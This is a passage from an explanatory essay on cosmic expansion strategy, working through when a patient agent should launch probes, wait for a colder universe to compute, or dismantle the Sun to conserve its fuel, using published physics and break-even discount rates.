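But the factor of 5.4 applies only to probes that coast all the way. The expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, and the effect is greater for slower probes. In the paper on space races, Sandberg gives the reach of a probe that stops once every billion years, collects local resources and launches again at its original speed. At 50% of light speed, the stops extend its reach by 86%, from 1.24 to 2.31 gigaparsecs. At 80%, they extend it by 60%, to about 3.7 gigaparsecs. An agent whose fusion probes made these stops could therefore reach about three quarters as much matter as one with coasting antimatter probes, without waiting for antimatter.

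If both kinds of probe could stop often, the distance they could reach would be proportional to their speed, and going from 80% to 99% of the speed of light would multiply the reachable matter by only 1.9. The longest worthwhile wait would then fall to about 3.5 billion years. This is a large correction to Armstrong's figures, but his conclusion still holds for an agent that is patient, safe and alone.

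Few agents may be in that position. Critics first pointed out that an agent that waits cannot count on its rivals to wait too. Rivals that left early could take the space around it, and might stop its later, faster probes from crossing their territory. They might also buy, copy or steal the better engine once someone else had developed it. Research would then give an agent less of an advantage than the calculation suggests, and claiming territory early would give it more. This is a milder version of the race in which Hanson's colonists abandon slow projects.

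Critics also objected that an agent can settle nearby space and do research at the same time. New settlements supply matter, energy and minds for the research, and a slow launch today does not prevent a faster one later. One reply was that Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is so far away that its resources would arrive too late to help much. That is reasonable for other galaxies, but not for the Milky Way, because an agent could put all of its roughly 250 billion stars to work within a few hundred thousand years. At Ord's loss rate, the agent would lose less than one part in 10,000 of the reachable galaxies in that time.

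### When a late start arrives first

Sandberg gives a simple rule for how long a delay can be. Suppose one ship leaves now at speed v₁ for a destination at distance L, and another leaves after a delay d at a higher speed v₂. The first takes L/v₁ and the second takes d + L/v₂, so the later ship arrives first if

d < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂).

For speeds of 80% and 99% of light speed, the bracket comes to 0.24 years for each light-year travelled. A ship bound for the nearest star, about four light-years away, should wait at most a year for the faster engine. A ship bound for Andromeda could wait 600,000 years, and one bound for a galaxy a billion light-years away could wait 240 million. Over a billion light-years, even a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth a year's wait. (The rule ignores the expansion of space, so it becomes less exact at the greatest distances.)

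The rule also gives the distance at which a later, faster group catches up with an earlier one. If an impatient group leaves at 80% of the speed of light and a patient one leaves a million years later at 99%, the patient group catches up about 4.2 million light-years out. The impatient group reaches Andromeda and a few other nearby galaxies first, but the patient group is first to everything farther away, unless the impatient group has acquired the faster engine in the meantime.

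The rule includes no discount rate because it compares two arrival dates at the same place. An agent that wants a particular galaxy should prefer the earlier arrival, however patient it is. The rule can't be used to decide whether the galaxy is worth the trip.

Sandberg concludes that two rivals who share a starting point and expect engines to improve may both wait until no improvements are left. The group with more resources then wins, because it can send equally heavy probes to the same targets at higher speed. This gives the weaker group a reason to leave early and in secret, since surprise is its best chance.

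### Gathering resources first

An agent can also gain speed by collecting more energy before the long trip. In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. Group 1 has 80% of a solar system's resources and leaves at once at 83% of light speed, arriving after 240 years. If Group 2 also left at once, it could reach only 55% of light speed and would arrive after 361 years. Instead, it spreads through nearby space at that lower speed, gathers resources, and then uses everything it has for a single faster trip. If it times this well, it arrives after 214 years.

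Sandberg assumes that each cubic light-year holds 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources. The volume Group 2 can reach, and so the energy it can collect, grows with the cube of time. After about 12 years, it has expanded to a radius of six to seven light-years and gained the resources of nearly five solar systems, enough to travel at almost 99% of light speed. If it gathered resources for less than seven years, it would be too slow. After 40 years, it would be too late at any speed, because even light takes 200 years to make the trip.

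The example assumes that Group 2 can use the resources as soon as it reaches them. Sandberg notes that the strategy fails if converting them takes too long, and he and Armstrong had earlier estimated that this takes about 40 years. That delay would use up Group 2's entire margin in a 200-light-year race but would hardly matter over two million light-years. Group 1 also makes a serious mistake by ignoring the nearby sites, because its faster probes could have claimed them first.

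An agent with a distant goal has good reason to expand locally before the main launch, even without a rival, because gathering more resources first lets it travel faster. Dust and radiation soon limit its speed, though, and further gathering then adds little.

### How discounting limits the distance

Suppose matter is spread evenly through space and an agent uses it on arrival. The amount of matter at distance r grows as r², while its discounted value per unit falls as e^(−ρr/v), where ρ is the discount rate and v is the speed of the probes. The product r²e^(−ρr/v) is greatest at r = 2v/ρ. For probes travelling close to the speed of light, that distance is about 200 light-years at a discount rate of 1% a year. At that rate, 99.7% of the discounted value lies within 1,000 light-years, well inside the Milky Way.

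Adding up the value at all distances gives a total proportional to (v/ρ)³. If waiting T years raises the speed from v₁ to v₂, the agent gains a factor of (v₂/v₁)³ and loses a factor of e^(−ρT). The longest worthwhile wait is therefore

T = 3 ln(v₂/v₁) / ρ,

which for a rise from 80% to 99% comes to 0.64/ρ years.

| Discount rate per year | Distance at which value peaks | Longest worthwhile wait to go from 80% to 99% |
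|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 light-years | 64 years |
| One in a million | 2 million light-years | 640,000 years |
| One in a billion | 2 billion light-years | about 640 million years |
| One in a trillion | beyond the reachable universe | about 3.5 billion years |

The receding galaxies limit the wait only in the last row. In the other rows, discounting makes the agent leave long before it has lost much of the universe. Waiting a million years for 0.1% more speed is worthwhile only if ρ is below about 3 in a billion per year, so Armstrong's advice suits agents that are extremely patient even compared with others that have very long time horizons.

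Matter is spread unevenly, and Ord says cosmologists can begin to treat it as even only at scales of about 300 million light-years. Space two million light-years from Earth is mostly empty. An agent with a discount rate of one in a million per year would therefore settle the whole Milky Way, where a journey of 100,000 light-years reduces the value by only a tenth, and would then have to decide whether to go on to Andromeda. Matter there keeps about 8% of its weight, which might still be enough to justify a probe.

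Reaching the most distant galaxies takes far longer. Ord calculates that probes moving at or near light speed would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies in range, and 100 billion to reach 99% of them. An agent with a discount rate of one in a billion per year would give a galaxy reached in 30 billion years about 10⁻¹³ of the weight of one reached now. An agent that plans to store its energy until the universe is much colder cares less about when it arrives, as long as it arrives.

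An agent's goal can also limit which galaxies it can use. If the agent needs its matter in one place, or needs answers sent home, it can use only galaxies within half the limiting distance, about 8.2 billion light-years, because anything that goes farther can never return. That leaves an eighth of the reachable volume. This limit applies to a single enormous calculation, which has to bring its results together, but not to making paperclips, which can stay where the probes make them.

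### If dark energy is changing

All these distances assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Light leaving now can cover a total distance of c∫dt/a(t), measured at today's scale, where a(t) is the size of space relative to today. If a grows fast enough, this distance is finite even if the light travels forever. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) uses the same integral to define the future event horizon, which exists only if expansion keeps accelerating.

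Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. In 2025, results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, suggested that w may be changing. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports that DESI's data alone differ from a constant by 2.3σ. Adding measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow raises this to 3.1σ, a discrepancy that chance should produce about once in 500 tries. With supernovae included, it ranges from 2.8σ to 4.2σ, depending on the supernova catalogue. Physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery.

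Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether dark energy is constant. In January, the Dark Energy Survey published an analysis of all six years of its data. According to Live Science's *'The dream has come true'*, constant and changing dark energy fitted the data equally well, and neither explained how matter clusters. The survey's Ofer Lahav said in STFC's *Scientists release most detailed analysis on expanding Universe* that the headline results support a constant. In August, Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reported that a new result had moved part of the evidence back toward the standard model, in which dark energy is constant. But in November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey did not quite fit that model. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the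 astrophysicist Catherine Heymans said she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

If dark energy is fading, the acceleration might end. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (de Souza, Rodrigues and Alcaniz, 2025) found that a model with temporary acceleration is statistically competitive with the standard one. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) found, within a particular model of fading dark energy, a 93.8% preference for a future transition that may end in the collapse of the universe. That percentage holds only within that model, so it is not the probability of a collapse. Schilling calls a collapse a remote possibility.

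Ord works out what several values of w would mean for a civilisation that wants to expand. The table combines his cases with the possibility of collapse.

| Dark energy | Galaxies in reach | Effect on waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (w = −1) | about 20 billion | a million years costs 0.02% |
| Weaker, but expansion still accelerates (w between −1 and −1/3) | a finite number | roughly the same |
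| Too weak for expansion to keep accelerating (w above −1/3) | no fixed limit | no galaxy slips permanently out of reach |
| Fades and space collapses | depends on the date of the collapse | every plan has a deadline |
| Grows stronger (w below −1) | a finite number | expansion eventually tears even atoms apart, so every plan has a deadline |

Under most of these changes, the loss from a short delay is still small. Any finite limit still shrinks by about one light-year a year at present, so the fraction lost each year is 3 divided by the limiting distance in light-years. If that distance were half what Ord calculates, a million-year delay would lose about 0.04% instead of 0.02%. At a tenth of his distance, the loss would be about 0.2%.

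Plans that need hundreds of billions of years depend much more on how the universe's expansion changes. If the acceleration ends, an agent could in principle keep reaching new galaxies forever, and the distances that Armstrong and Sandberg calculated would no longer be permanent limits. Ord doubts that this would bring unlimited resources, because most matter may have decayed before a probe arrives and other civilisations may have claimed the rest. If the universe instead collapses or tears apart, agents that use their resources before then will have the advantage.

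An agent that discounts at 1% a year can ignore the question of whether to expand at once or wait, since nearly everything it values lies within 1,000 light-years, where gravity overcomes the expansion of space. A patient agent has time to measure dark energy before choosing its plan. DESI's analysis of its full five years of data, from about 47 million galaxies and quasars, is due in 2027. Even if the agent spent another thousand years observing, it would lose only about one part in five million of the galaxies it could reach.

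## Physical calculations: whether to spend energy now or in a colder universe

Once a probe has reached another galaxy and secured fuel there, the agent still has to decide when to use it. Computation takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is cooling. A perfectly patient agent might therefore do best to leave almost all of the fuel unused for a trillion years. Critics reply that the agent could do a good deal of work in the meantime and still benefit from the cold.

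### Dyson's plan for living forever

In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could continue forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that the universe expands and cools without end, and that minds can run on any material with the right structure. He also assumed that a creature rebuilt to run at a lower temperature would have the same experiences as the original, only more slowly. At half the temperature, it would think half as fast but use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

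Slowing down is not enough, because the creature has to get rid of its waste heat. The heat it produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most heat its matter can radiate falls with the cube, so it can't cool below a certain temperature. Once it reaches that temperature, it uses energy at a fixed minimum rate until its store runs out.

Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, waking for short periods and keeping its radiator running while it sleeps, so that the heat has more time to escape. In his example, the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Total experience then grows as t^(1/4), without limit, while total energy use stays finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could survive forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

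This plan suits an agent that wants to last as long as possible. It is worth much less to an agent that discounts by clock time, because the universe has to become 16 times older for the agent's total experience to double.

Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, objected that constant dark energy keeps space permanently slightly above absolute zero. Running anything below that temperature requires refrigeration, which uses energy, so a finite store of energy can support only a finite amount of experience. They argued that hibernation would fail in other ever-expanding universes too, because an alarm clock needs power and will eventually break, and a sleeper can't repair it. They also concluded that any civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy, because matter and radiation thin out faster than its machines can extend their reach. They still thought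 this could be enough for life to last more than 10⁵⁰ years.

According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that the core of his argument survives if analog computers replace digital ones. In 1979 he had suggested storing memories in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars. But his scenario still doesn't work if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. In that case, an agent has to work out how to get the most from a limited store of energy, rather than how to make it last forever.

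### What it takes to erase a bit

Resetting a bit to 0 when it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 reduces its possible states from two to one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder can't fall, so disorder must increase elsewhere, usually through the release of heat. If the heat goes into surroundings at temperature T, the minimum heat released is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and 2.6×10⁻²³ joules at 2.7 K, the present temperature of the cosmic background radiation.

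Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, cites an experiment in which researchers moved a microscopic bead between two wells. The energy they used approached the Landauer limit as they slowed the process down. Computer chips are much less efficient. Gurses gives a figure of 6.5×10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch for a high-performance logic gate in 2023, more than 200,000 times the limit at room temperature.

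Refrigerating the chip doesn't lower the limit, which depends on the temperature at which the heat finally leaves. If a pump carries heat from a chip at 3 K to a radiator at 300 K, each erasure takes at least as much energy in total as it would on a chip at 300 K.

The limit applies to erasing information, which computation doesn't always require. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run every step backwards until its memory is blank again. In principle, this reversible computer uses energy only to set up the input and record the output.

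Sandberg and colleagues argue that even an agent with reversible computers must erase some bits, because new records need blank memory and stored data pick up errors. Correcting an error moves the disorder into a spare bit, which the agent has to clear before using it again.

Speed also matters. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel point out that driving a reversible computer forward creates a kind of friction. This friction adds a/τ of disorder per step, where τ is the time each step takes and a is a constant. If errors arise at a steady rate, they add another bτ per step, where b is a second constant. The total is lowest at τ = √(a/b), so an agent short of usable energy should run its computers slowly, but not as slowly as possible.

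### The case for waiting until it is colder

Sandberg and colleagues say the most efficient way to get rid of heat is to send it to the coldest surroundings naturally available, usually the background radiation. The temperature of this radiation is inversely proportional to the size of space. As dark energy comes to dominate, space grows exponentially, so the number of bits an agent can erase with a joule does too.

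The cooling ends after 1.4 trillion years, when the background radiation becomes colder than the permanent warmth of about 2.7×10⁻³⁰ K that Krauss and Starkman described. An erasure would then need only about 2.6×10⁻⁵³ joules, which accounts for the gain of 10³⁰. With that gain, the energy in the Earth's mass would be enough for about 100 times as many erasures as the energy in all the mass in the observable universe would be now.

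The break-even rate for the full wait is ln(10³⁰) divided by 1.4 trillion years, or about 5×10⁻¹¹ a year, as before. Once the expansion is exponential, a joule becomes twice as useful roughly every 12 billion years, so shortening the wait from a trillion years to 12 billion would barely change the break-even rate.

The exact date of the lowest temperature makes little difference either. Krauss and Starkman calculate that the expansion will stretch light by a factor of 5,000 every 150 billion years. At that pace the cooling takes about 1.2 trillion years, and the break-even rate is 6×10⁻¹¹.

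The full wait also requires a hazard rate that falls towards zero. Sandberg and colleagues support that possibility by citing a proof that a system can have a positive chance of surviving forever if it keeps adding backup copies, even very slowly.

The lowest temperature depends on dark energy staying constant. *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (Vakili, 2026) calculates the minimum heat per erasure, assuming that the universe's horizon sets the temperature of the surroundings. With constant dark energy (w = −1), this minimum stops falling. If w is constant but above −1, the minimum keeps falling in inverse proportion to the age of the universe. In that case, an agent with a linear goal should wait until the universe is about 1/(ρ+λ) years old. If ρ and λ are both zero, the agent again has no best date to stop waiting, although Sandberg and colleagues suggest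 that the decay of matter would eventually set one.

The LessWrong post *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy* objects that nobody can yet be sure how the universe will end, and that an AI might need the results of its computations early to influence the outcome. That is a good reason to do some computing now, but such research might take only a tiny part of a galaxy's energy.

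### Why running slowly also helps

Waiting for a cold sky isn't enough if the agent's own computers keep it warm. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that fills a sphere of radius r and uses power P. Its temperature is

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T₀⁴]^(1/4),

where T₀ is the temperature of the sky and σ is the constant that relates temperature to radiated heat. When the civilisation's own heat dominates, T is proportional to P^(1/4). It can then make erasures at a rate proportional to P^(3/4). Since the energy lasts for a time proportional to 1/P, the total number of erasures is proportional to P^(−1/4). Using energy 10,000 times more slowly therefore gives ten times as many erasures in the end.

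Using even very little power prevents a civilisation from getting the full gain. In one of the paper's examples, a civilisation the size of a supercluster, with a radius of 163 million light-years, uses one watt. That keeps it at 2.8×10⁻¹¹ K, about 10¹⁹ times the lowest temperature of the sky. It therefore gets about 10¹¹ times as many erasures per joule as it would today, instead of the full 10³⁰ times.

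The paper gives three scenarios for using up the ordinary matter of a supercluster. The table's last column and the duration of the third scenario are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Working temperature | Power | Duration | Total erasures | Gain over 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6×10⁻⁶ K | 5.7×10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 10⁸⁰ (but see below) | 400,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 5.7×10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 300 million |
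| close to 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

The figure of 10⁸⁰ appears to be a mistake. The power, temperature and duration in the same row give about 10⁹⁰, and the same energy would be enough for more than 10⁸⁴ erasures even at today's 3 K.

In the first scenario, the civilisation finishes before its protons decay. The second includes the limits of memory. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling rather than heat, so further cooling does less to prevent them. The sky will be that cold in about 270 billion years, which Sandberg and colleagues suggest as another sensible time to start. In the third, the civilisation must wait about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure for the heat to escape.

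Matter may not stay stable long enough for the second and third scenarios. Sandberg and colleagues use a lower limit of 10³⁴ years for the proton's lifetime, so protons might decay too soon. The third scenario would also continue long after 10⁶⁵ years, the time in which Dyson calculated that solid matter flows like a liquid.

These scenarios also require a very patient agent. Because the rate of erasure grows as P^(3/4), an agent with a linear goal should spend energy like the cake owner with η = 1/4, using about 4ρ of what remains each year. For the stock to last 10³³ years, ρ + λ can be at most about 3×10⁻³⁴ a year. The limit is about 4×10⁻⁴⁶ for the second scenario and below 10⁻¹³⁰ for the third. The wait of 1.4 trillion years is tiny compared with any of these durations, so an agent could be patient enough to wait but still far too impatient to run this slowly. The slowest scenarios make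 sense only if the agent doesn't discount by clock time and its hazard rate keeps falling.

### Keeping the waste heat instead of waiting

Bennett and colleagues argue that the case for waiting overlooks places to put disorder other than the background radiation. Any matter that isn't already as disordered as possible can take it. An agent uses up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from its most disordered state, when it erases a bit. It can erase one bit of error with one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

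Bennett and colleagues built a simple model to find out when waiting would help. It contains a memory full of random bits, a machine that erases them, a background that gets colder, and an energy store that can do a great deal of work but can't absorb disorder. The disorder from erasing bits can then go only into the background, so the agent does better to wait until the background is colder. They argue that real energy stores aren't like this, because the universe now contains enormous amounts of matter at different temperatures, all of which can absorb more disorder.

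Two identical blocks of matter, one at 400 K and one at 100 K, show how this works. An engine running on the difference can power an eraser and put the memory's disorder into the colder block until both are at 250 K. If C is the heat capacity of each block, the number of bits erased, in units of C/(k ln 2), is

ln[250² / (400 × 100)] = 0.45.

None of the heat has left the blocks, so the agent can still use it when the sky is colder. Bennett and colleagues calculate how many bits an agent can erase by letting a block at temperature T_R cool to the temperature T of the sky:

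N = [C/(k ln 2)] × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)].

The next table applies this formula to the two blocks, assuming perfect insulation and a sky that cools from 3 K to 0.03 K.

| What the agent does | Erased now | Erased when the sky is at 0.03 K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 16,647.06 | 16,647.06 |
| Works now and keeps the heat | 0.45 | 16,646.61 | 16,647.06 |
| Works now and releases the heat | 156 | 94 × 2 | 345 |

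Working early reduces later work by the same amount, so the agent loses nothing overall. It loses heavily only if it releases its heat while the sky is still warm, which Bennett and colleagues compare to eating the seed corn.

They conclude that an agent has no reason to delay until two conditions hold. It must control all the matter it can reach well enough to prevent unwanted heat flow, and it must have used up all the differences within that matter, so that everything is at the same temperature. The present universe is very far from that state. The argument also applies to goals other than computation. An agent that wants to arrange galaxies into works of art loses negentropy to friction, and it has no more reason to wait than an agent that wants to compute.

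### When waiting does help

Once both conditions hold, the agent can use only the temperature difference between its own matter and the sky. Bennett and colleagues compare a greedy strategy, which uses every small drop in the sky's temperature as it happens, with a patient one, which waits for the lowest temperature.

Suppose the agent has a block at 300 K and the sky will cool from 3 K to 0.03 K. A patient agent that waits for the sky to cool erases 9,990, in the same units as before. A greedy agent erases 94 immediately, which cools its block to 3 K. How much more the greedy agent erases depends on how often it uses the block after that.

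| When the agent uses the block again | Further units erased |
|---|---|
| once, when the sky reaches 0.03 K | 94 |
| each time the sky's temperature halves | about 2 |
| each time it falls by 10% | 0.25 |
| each time it falls by 1% | 0.02 |

The number of bits erased after each small drop is proportional to the square of the drop. If the drops are ten times smaller, there are ten times as many of them, but the agent erases only a hundredth as many bits after each, so the total falls to a tenth. If the agent responds continuously, there is no further gain.

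Even then, the agent might not have to wait. Bennett and colleagues suggest that it could trap some of the background radiation in an insulated container and use that radiation as a new, colder store. The disorder would go into radiation that the agent still controls, so the agent could reverse the process later. It could repeat this until it ran out of matter for containers. The agent therefore has another reason to take control of matter as the sky cools, including matter with no useful energy.

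The rebuttal by Bennett and colleagues uses a model they had to reconstruct from an informal argument, and it treats the background as an infinite supply of radiation at a set temperature. They say that if an agent can reach only a finite number of photons, both their conclusions and those of Sandberg and colleagues might fail. Exchanging heat with the radiation also takes longer as it thins out. They don't calculate how well an agent could insulate its stores, or what difference the finite size of atoms would make. They are also unsure whether waiting would help in a more realistic model even after all matter had reached the same temperature.

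Insulation seems especially important. An agent that works now and stores its heat needs containers that hardly leak for billions of years, while one that leaves its fuel as cold hydrogen has much less heat to contain. The amount of work an agent can do early also depends on how much cold, orderly matter it has. In the two-block example, the agent could do only 0.45 units of work early and had to wait for a colder sky to do nearly all the rest.

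So the rebuttal removes the reason to do nothing, but a colder universe is still valuable. A sufficiently patient agent should do whatever it can now without releasing heat, and save the rest for later. A less patient one should release the heat and get more done now. In the example, where the sky takes about 80 billion years to cool, an agent prefers to release its heat now if ρ + λ is above about 6×10⁻¹¹ a year. This threshold is nearly the same as before, but it now determines whether the agent releases its heat now or later, rather than whether it works at all.

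### Cold places that already exist

Gurses states the limit in a form that allows for both sides of the dispute. A civilisation can erase random bits no faster than the rate at which it can dispose of entropy, divided by k ln 2. The entropy can go into a cold sink, a stock of orderly matter, or another conserved quantity such as the spin of particles. A new place to put entropy would therefore help as much as a colder universe.

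A large black hole is one such place. Sandberg and colleagues note that the largest are far colder than the background radiation and will stay so for hundreds of billions of years. By the standard formula, a black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6×10⁻¹⁷ K. In principle, an agent that sent its heat there could get about 4×10¹⁶ times as many erasures per joule as by radiating into today's sky. This would be very slow, because radiation that cold has a wavelength longer than the black hole's diameter, so the hole absorbs it poorly.

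An agent can get a smaller gain by moving away from its star. In *Slysh haloes* (2026), the astronomer Michael Garrett calculates that an object 100 times as far from the Sun as Earth would settle at 28 K, and one 550 times as far would settle at 12 K. A computer near the Landauer limit could erase 30 times as many bits per joule at 10 K as at 300 K. Garrett mentions the rebuttal as a reason to doubt that civilisations would wait, and adds that even a dormant civilisation would need some equipment for keeping watch.

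Colder computers need much larger radiators, though. Radiating one watt of waste heat takes about 0.001 square metres of radiator at 300 K and 425 square metres at 12 K. Moving to the colder site therefore lets each joule do 25 times as much computation but requires nearly 400,000 times the radiator area per watt.

Garrett discusses a 2023 analysis by the astronomer Jason Wright, who concluded instead that advanced technology would probably run warm. Wright assumed that building material is scarce. For a complete shell around a star, doubling the rate of computation by running colder takes 16 times as much mass. Garrett replies that a long-lived civilisation may be shorter of energy than of material, and that thin sheets made from comets and asteroids could be enough. The agent's discount rate bears on this disagreement because the agent has to gather the material first, and the energy savings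 arrive over the following ages. A more patient agent therefore has more reason to build large, cold computers far from the star instead of small, warm ones near it.

### Avoiding waste, running slowly and waiting

The break-even rule lets us compare these ways of getting more from the same energy. The times in the first two rows of the table are invented, and the table leaves out building costs. In the third row, the agent's own heat determines its temperature.

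| Change | Gain in erasures | Time involved | Break-even rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 2023 logic gates with ones at the Landauer limit | 200,000 times | 100 years | 12% |
| Move computers from 300 K to 10 K | 30 times | 1,000 years | 0.3% |
| Use the stock over 10 million years instead of 1,000 | 10 times | 10 million years | about 1 in a million |
| Wait for a sky at 10⁻⁸ K | 300 million times | 270 billion years | 7×10⁻¹¹ |
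| Wait for the coldest sky | 10³⁰ times | 1.4 trillion years | 5×10⁻¹¹ |

Almost any agent that plans beyond a few decades should therefore avoid waste. Running slowly requires much more patience, but an agent with a horizon of a few million years could gain from it. Waiting for a colder universe makes sense only if the combined discount and hazard rate is below about one in ten billion a year. Even then, if Bennett and colleagues are right, an agent should keep working as long as it can store the waste heat.

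All of this assumes that the agent wants as many computations as possible. Suppose instead that it wants only the answer to one question, which takes 10⁴⁰ erasures to find. At the Landauer limit and today's background temperature, those erasures use about 2.6×10¹⁷ joules, which the Sun gives off in less than a billionth of a second. Waiting would save such an agent almost no energy.

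## A worked case: whether to take the Sun apart to save its fuel

An agent that wants to save energy for a colder universe has to decide what to do about the Sun, which burns its hydrogen whether or not anyone uses the light. The Sun holds 99.8% of the solar system's mass, according to *Black Holes* (2011), so it is by far the largest local store of fuel. The agent could stop the burning by taking the Sun apart, but the project would be huge and the return would come very late.

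### How star lifting works

Star lifting means removing matter from a star, to use it elsewhere or to make the star burn more slowly. David Criswell popularised the idea in 1985. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) describes a swarm of orbiting mirrors that focus sunlight on a small patch of the Sun until the gas there moves fast enough to escape. Other designs use lasers, or squeeze the Sun with magnetic fields and steer the gas out in jets.

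The agent then has to cool the gas and store it. According to *A Dying Universe*, a ball of hydrogen ignites only if it has at least 0.08 times the Sun's mass, so thirteen slightly smaller balls could hold all the gas without igniting. Scoggins and Kipping (2022) admit in *Lazarus Stars* that capturing the energy and storing the gas in stable orbits would take "a leap of the imagination".

A star's brightness rises roughly as its mass to the power 3.5, but its fuel rises only in proportion to its mass, so its lifetime varies roughly as mass to the power −2.5. Halving a star's mass therefore makes it about 11 times dimmer and lets it last about 5.7 times as long.

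Multiplying those two numbers shows that the lighter star gives off half as much energy in total. If the agent makes a second star from the gas it removed, the pair will give off the same total as the original would have, so by this formula splitting a star delays the use of its energy without saving any.

The saving comes from burning more of the fuel. A star like the Sun uses only about 10% of its fuel, according to *The Habitability of Planets Orbiting M-dwarf Stars* (2016), because the hydrogen in its outer layers never reaches the core. Stars below about 0.35 solar masses churn all the way through and burn nearly everything. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass should last about 3 trillion years by the formula, but the same paper gives 12 trillion. (*Nuclear astrophysics* (2011) warns that no single power law fits all stars.)

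Removing only a little gas would help much less than taking the Sun apart. Scoggins and Kipping calculated that removing 2×10¹⁹ kilograms a year, about 2% of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, would add 6 to 10 billion years to the Sun's main sequence, the long stage in which it fuses hydrogen in its core. They treated the Sun after removal as a naturally lighter star of the same age, though they acknowledge that its core would contain more heavy elements than that star's. Harry simulated the Sun's interior while removing gas two and a half times as fast, and found that this extended the main sequence by only 400 million years. Harry's result is easier to believe, because removing gas from the surface adds no fuel to the core.

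In the same simulation, Earth stayed in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion, because the lighter Sun was dimmer and its weaker gravity let Earth drift outward. Gentle star lifting therefore protects a planet well but saves little fuel. To save much fuel, the agent has to remove most of the Sun.

### The cost and the break-even rate

Taking the Sun apart completely takes at least its gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull all its matter far apart. For a uniform ball of mass M and radius R, this is (3/5)GM²/R, where G is the gravitational constant. With the Sun's mass and radius, the formula gives about 19 million years of the Sun's present output. A commenter on the 2025 essay *on eating the sun*, which predicts that someone will dismantle the Sun within 10,000 years, gives nearly the same figure.

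The real Sun is much denser at its centre, and a standard model of such a star gives a gravitational binding energy of 1.5GM²/R, or about 47 million years of the Sun's output. The Sun already holds roughly half of that energy as heat, so a perfectly efficient agent would have to add about 24 million years' worth.

Real methods could be far less efficient. Scoggins and Kipping also use Gregory Matloff's estimate of the energy needed to drive gas off the surface, which is about 100 times the theoretical minimum per kilogram. At that rate, removing nine tenths of the Sun would take nearly three billion years of its output.

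Even this is small compared with the energy in the fuel. If the agent could fuse all the hydrogen left in the Sun, it would get about 70 billion years' worth of sunlight at the present rate, while the Sun left alone has about 5 billion years of steady burning ahead. Each kilogram of gas would return 22 to 2,200 times the energy spent lifting it.

Whether the plan is worthwhile depends on when the agent gets that energy. The table compares three versions of the plan with collecting sunlight and using it as it arrives. It assumes a linear goal, a Sun that keeps its present brightness for 5 billion years, and energy that is equally useful at any date.

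| Plan | What the agent gains | Break-even rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lift gas and fuse each batch, with energy back after 100 years | 22 times the energy spent | 3% |
| Take the whole Sun apart over 50 million years, then fuse the hydrogen quickly | 14 times as much energy | 2 in 10 million |
| Turn the Sun into ten red dwarfs that last 12 trillion years | 14 times as much energy | 1 in a trillion |

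Mining the Sun for immediate use could suit an agent that plans a few decades ahead. Saving its fuel in ten red dwarfs suits only an extremely patient agent, because together they would give off about 0.6% of the Sun's present light. If energy becomes more useful as the universe cools, the break-even discount rate for the red dwarfs could rise to about 5 in 100 billion, which is close to the rate for waiting until the sky is coldest.

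An agent that takes the Sun apart may therefore be in a hurry. *on eating the sun* expects a superintelligence to want the matter for building computers, and competing groups to want it before their rivals get it. Finishing in 10,000 years would take about 2,400 times the Sun's power output, even with perfect efficiency. One commenter suggests that the lifted hydrogen could fuel the lifting of more hydrogen, so the rate of work would grow exponentially. Another points out that working so fast would produce a lot of waste heat. The 10,000-year figure is a guess about technology and isn't based on a design.

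### What the agent loses by letting the Sun shine

Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a star like the Sun radiates about 0.07% of its mass, assuming ten billion years of steady output, which fits Ord's figure of less than 0.1%. They say that if an agent can't turn mass into energy, it would be rational to stop the burning or at least collect the light.

Their figure leaves out the Sun's final stages, when it swells into a red giant and burns its fuel much faster. Harry's simulation ends with a white dwarf that has 54% of the Sun's present mass. A white dwarf of that mass is mostly carbon and oxygen, so more than half of the Sun's matter will have fused by then. The estimates below include those stages and assume that nobody uses the light.

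| How long the Sun keeps burning | Loss to an agent limited to fusion | Loss to an agent that can convert all mass to energy |
|---|---|---|
| Another million years | 0.0014% | 0.000007% |
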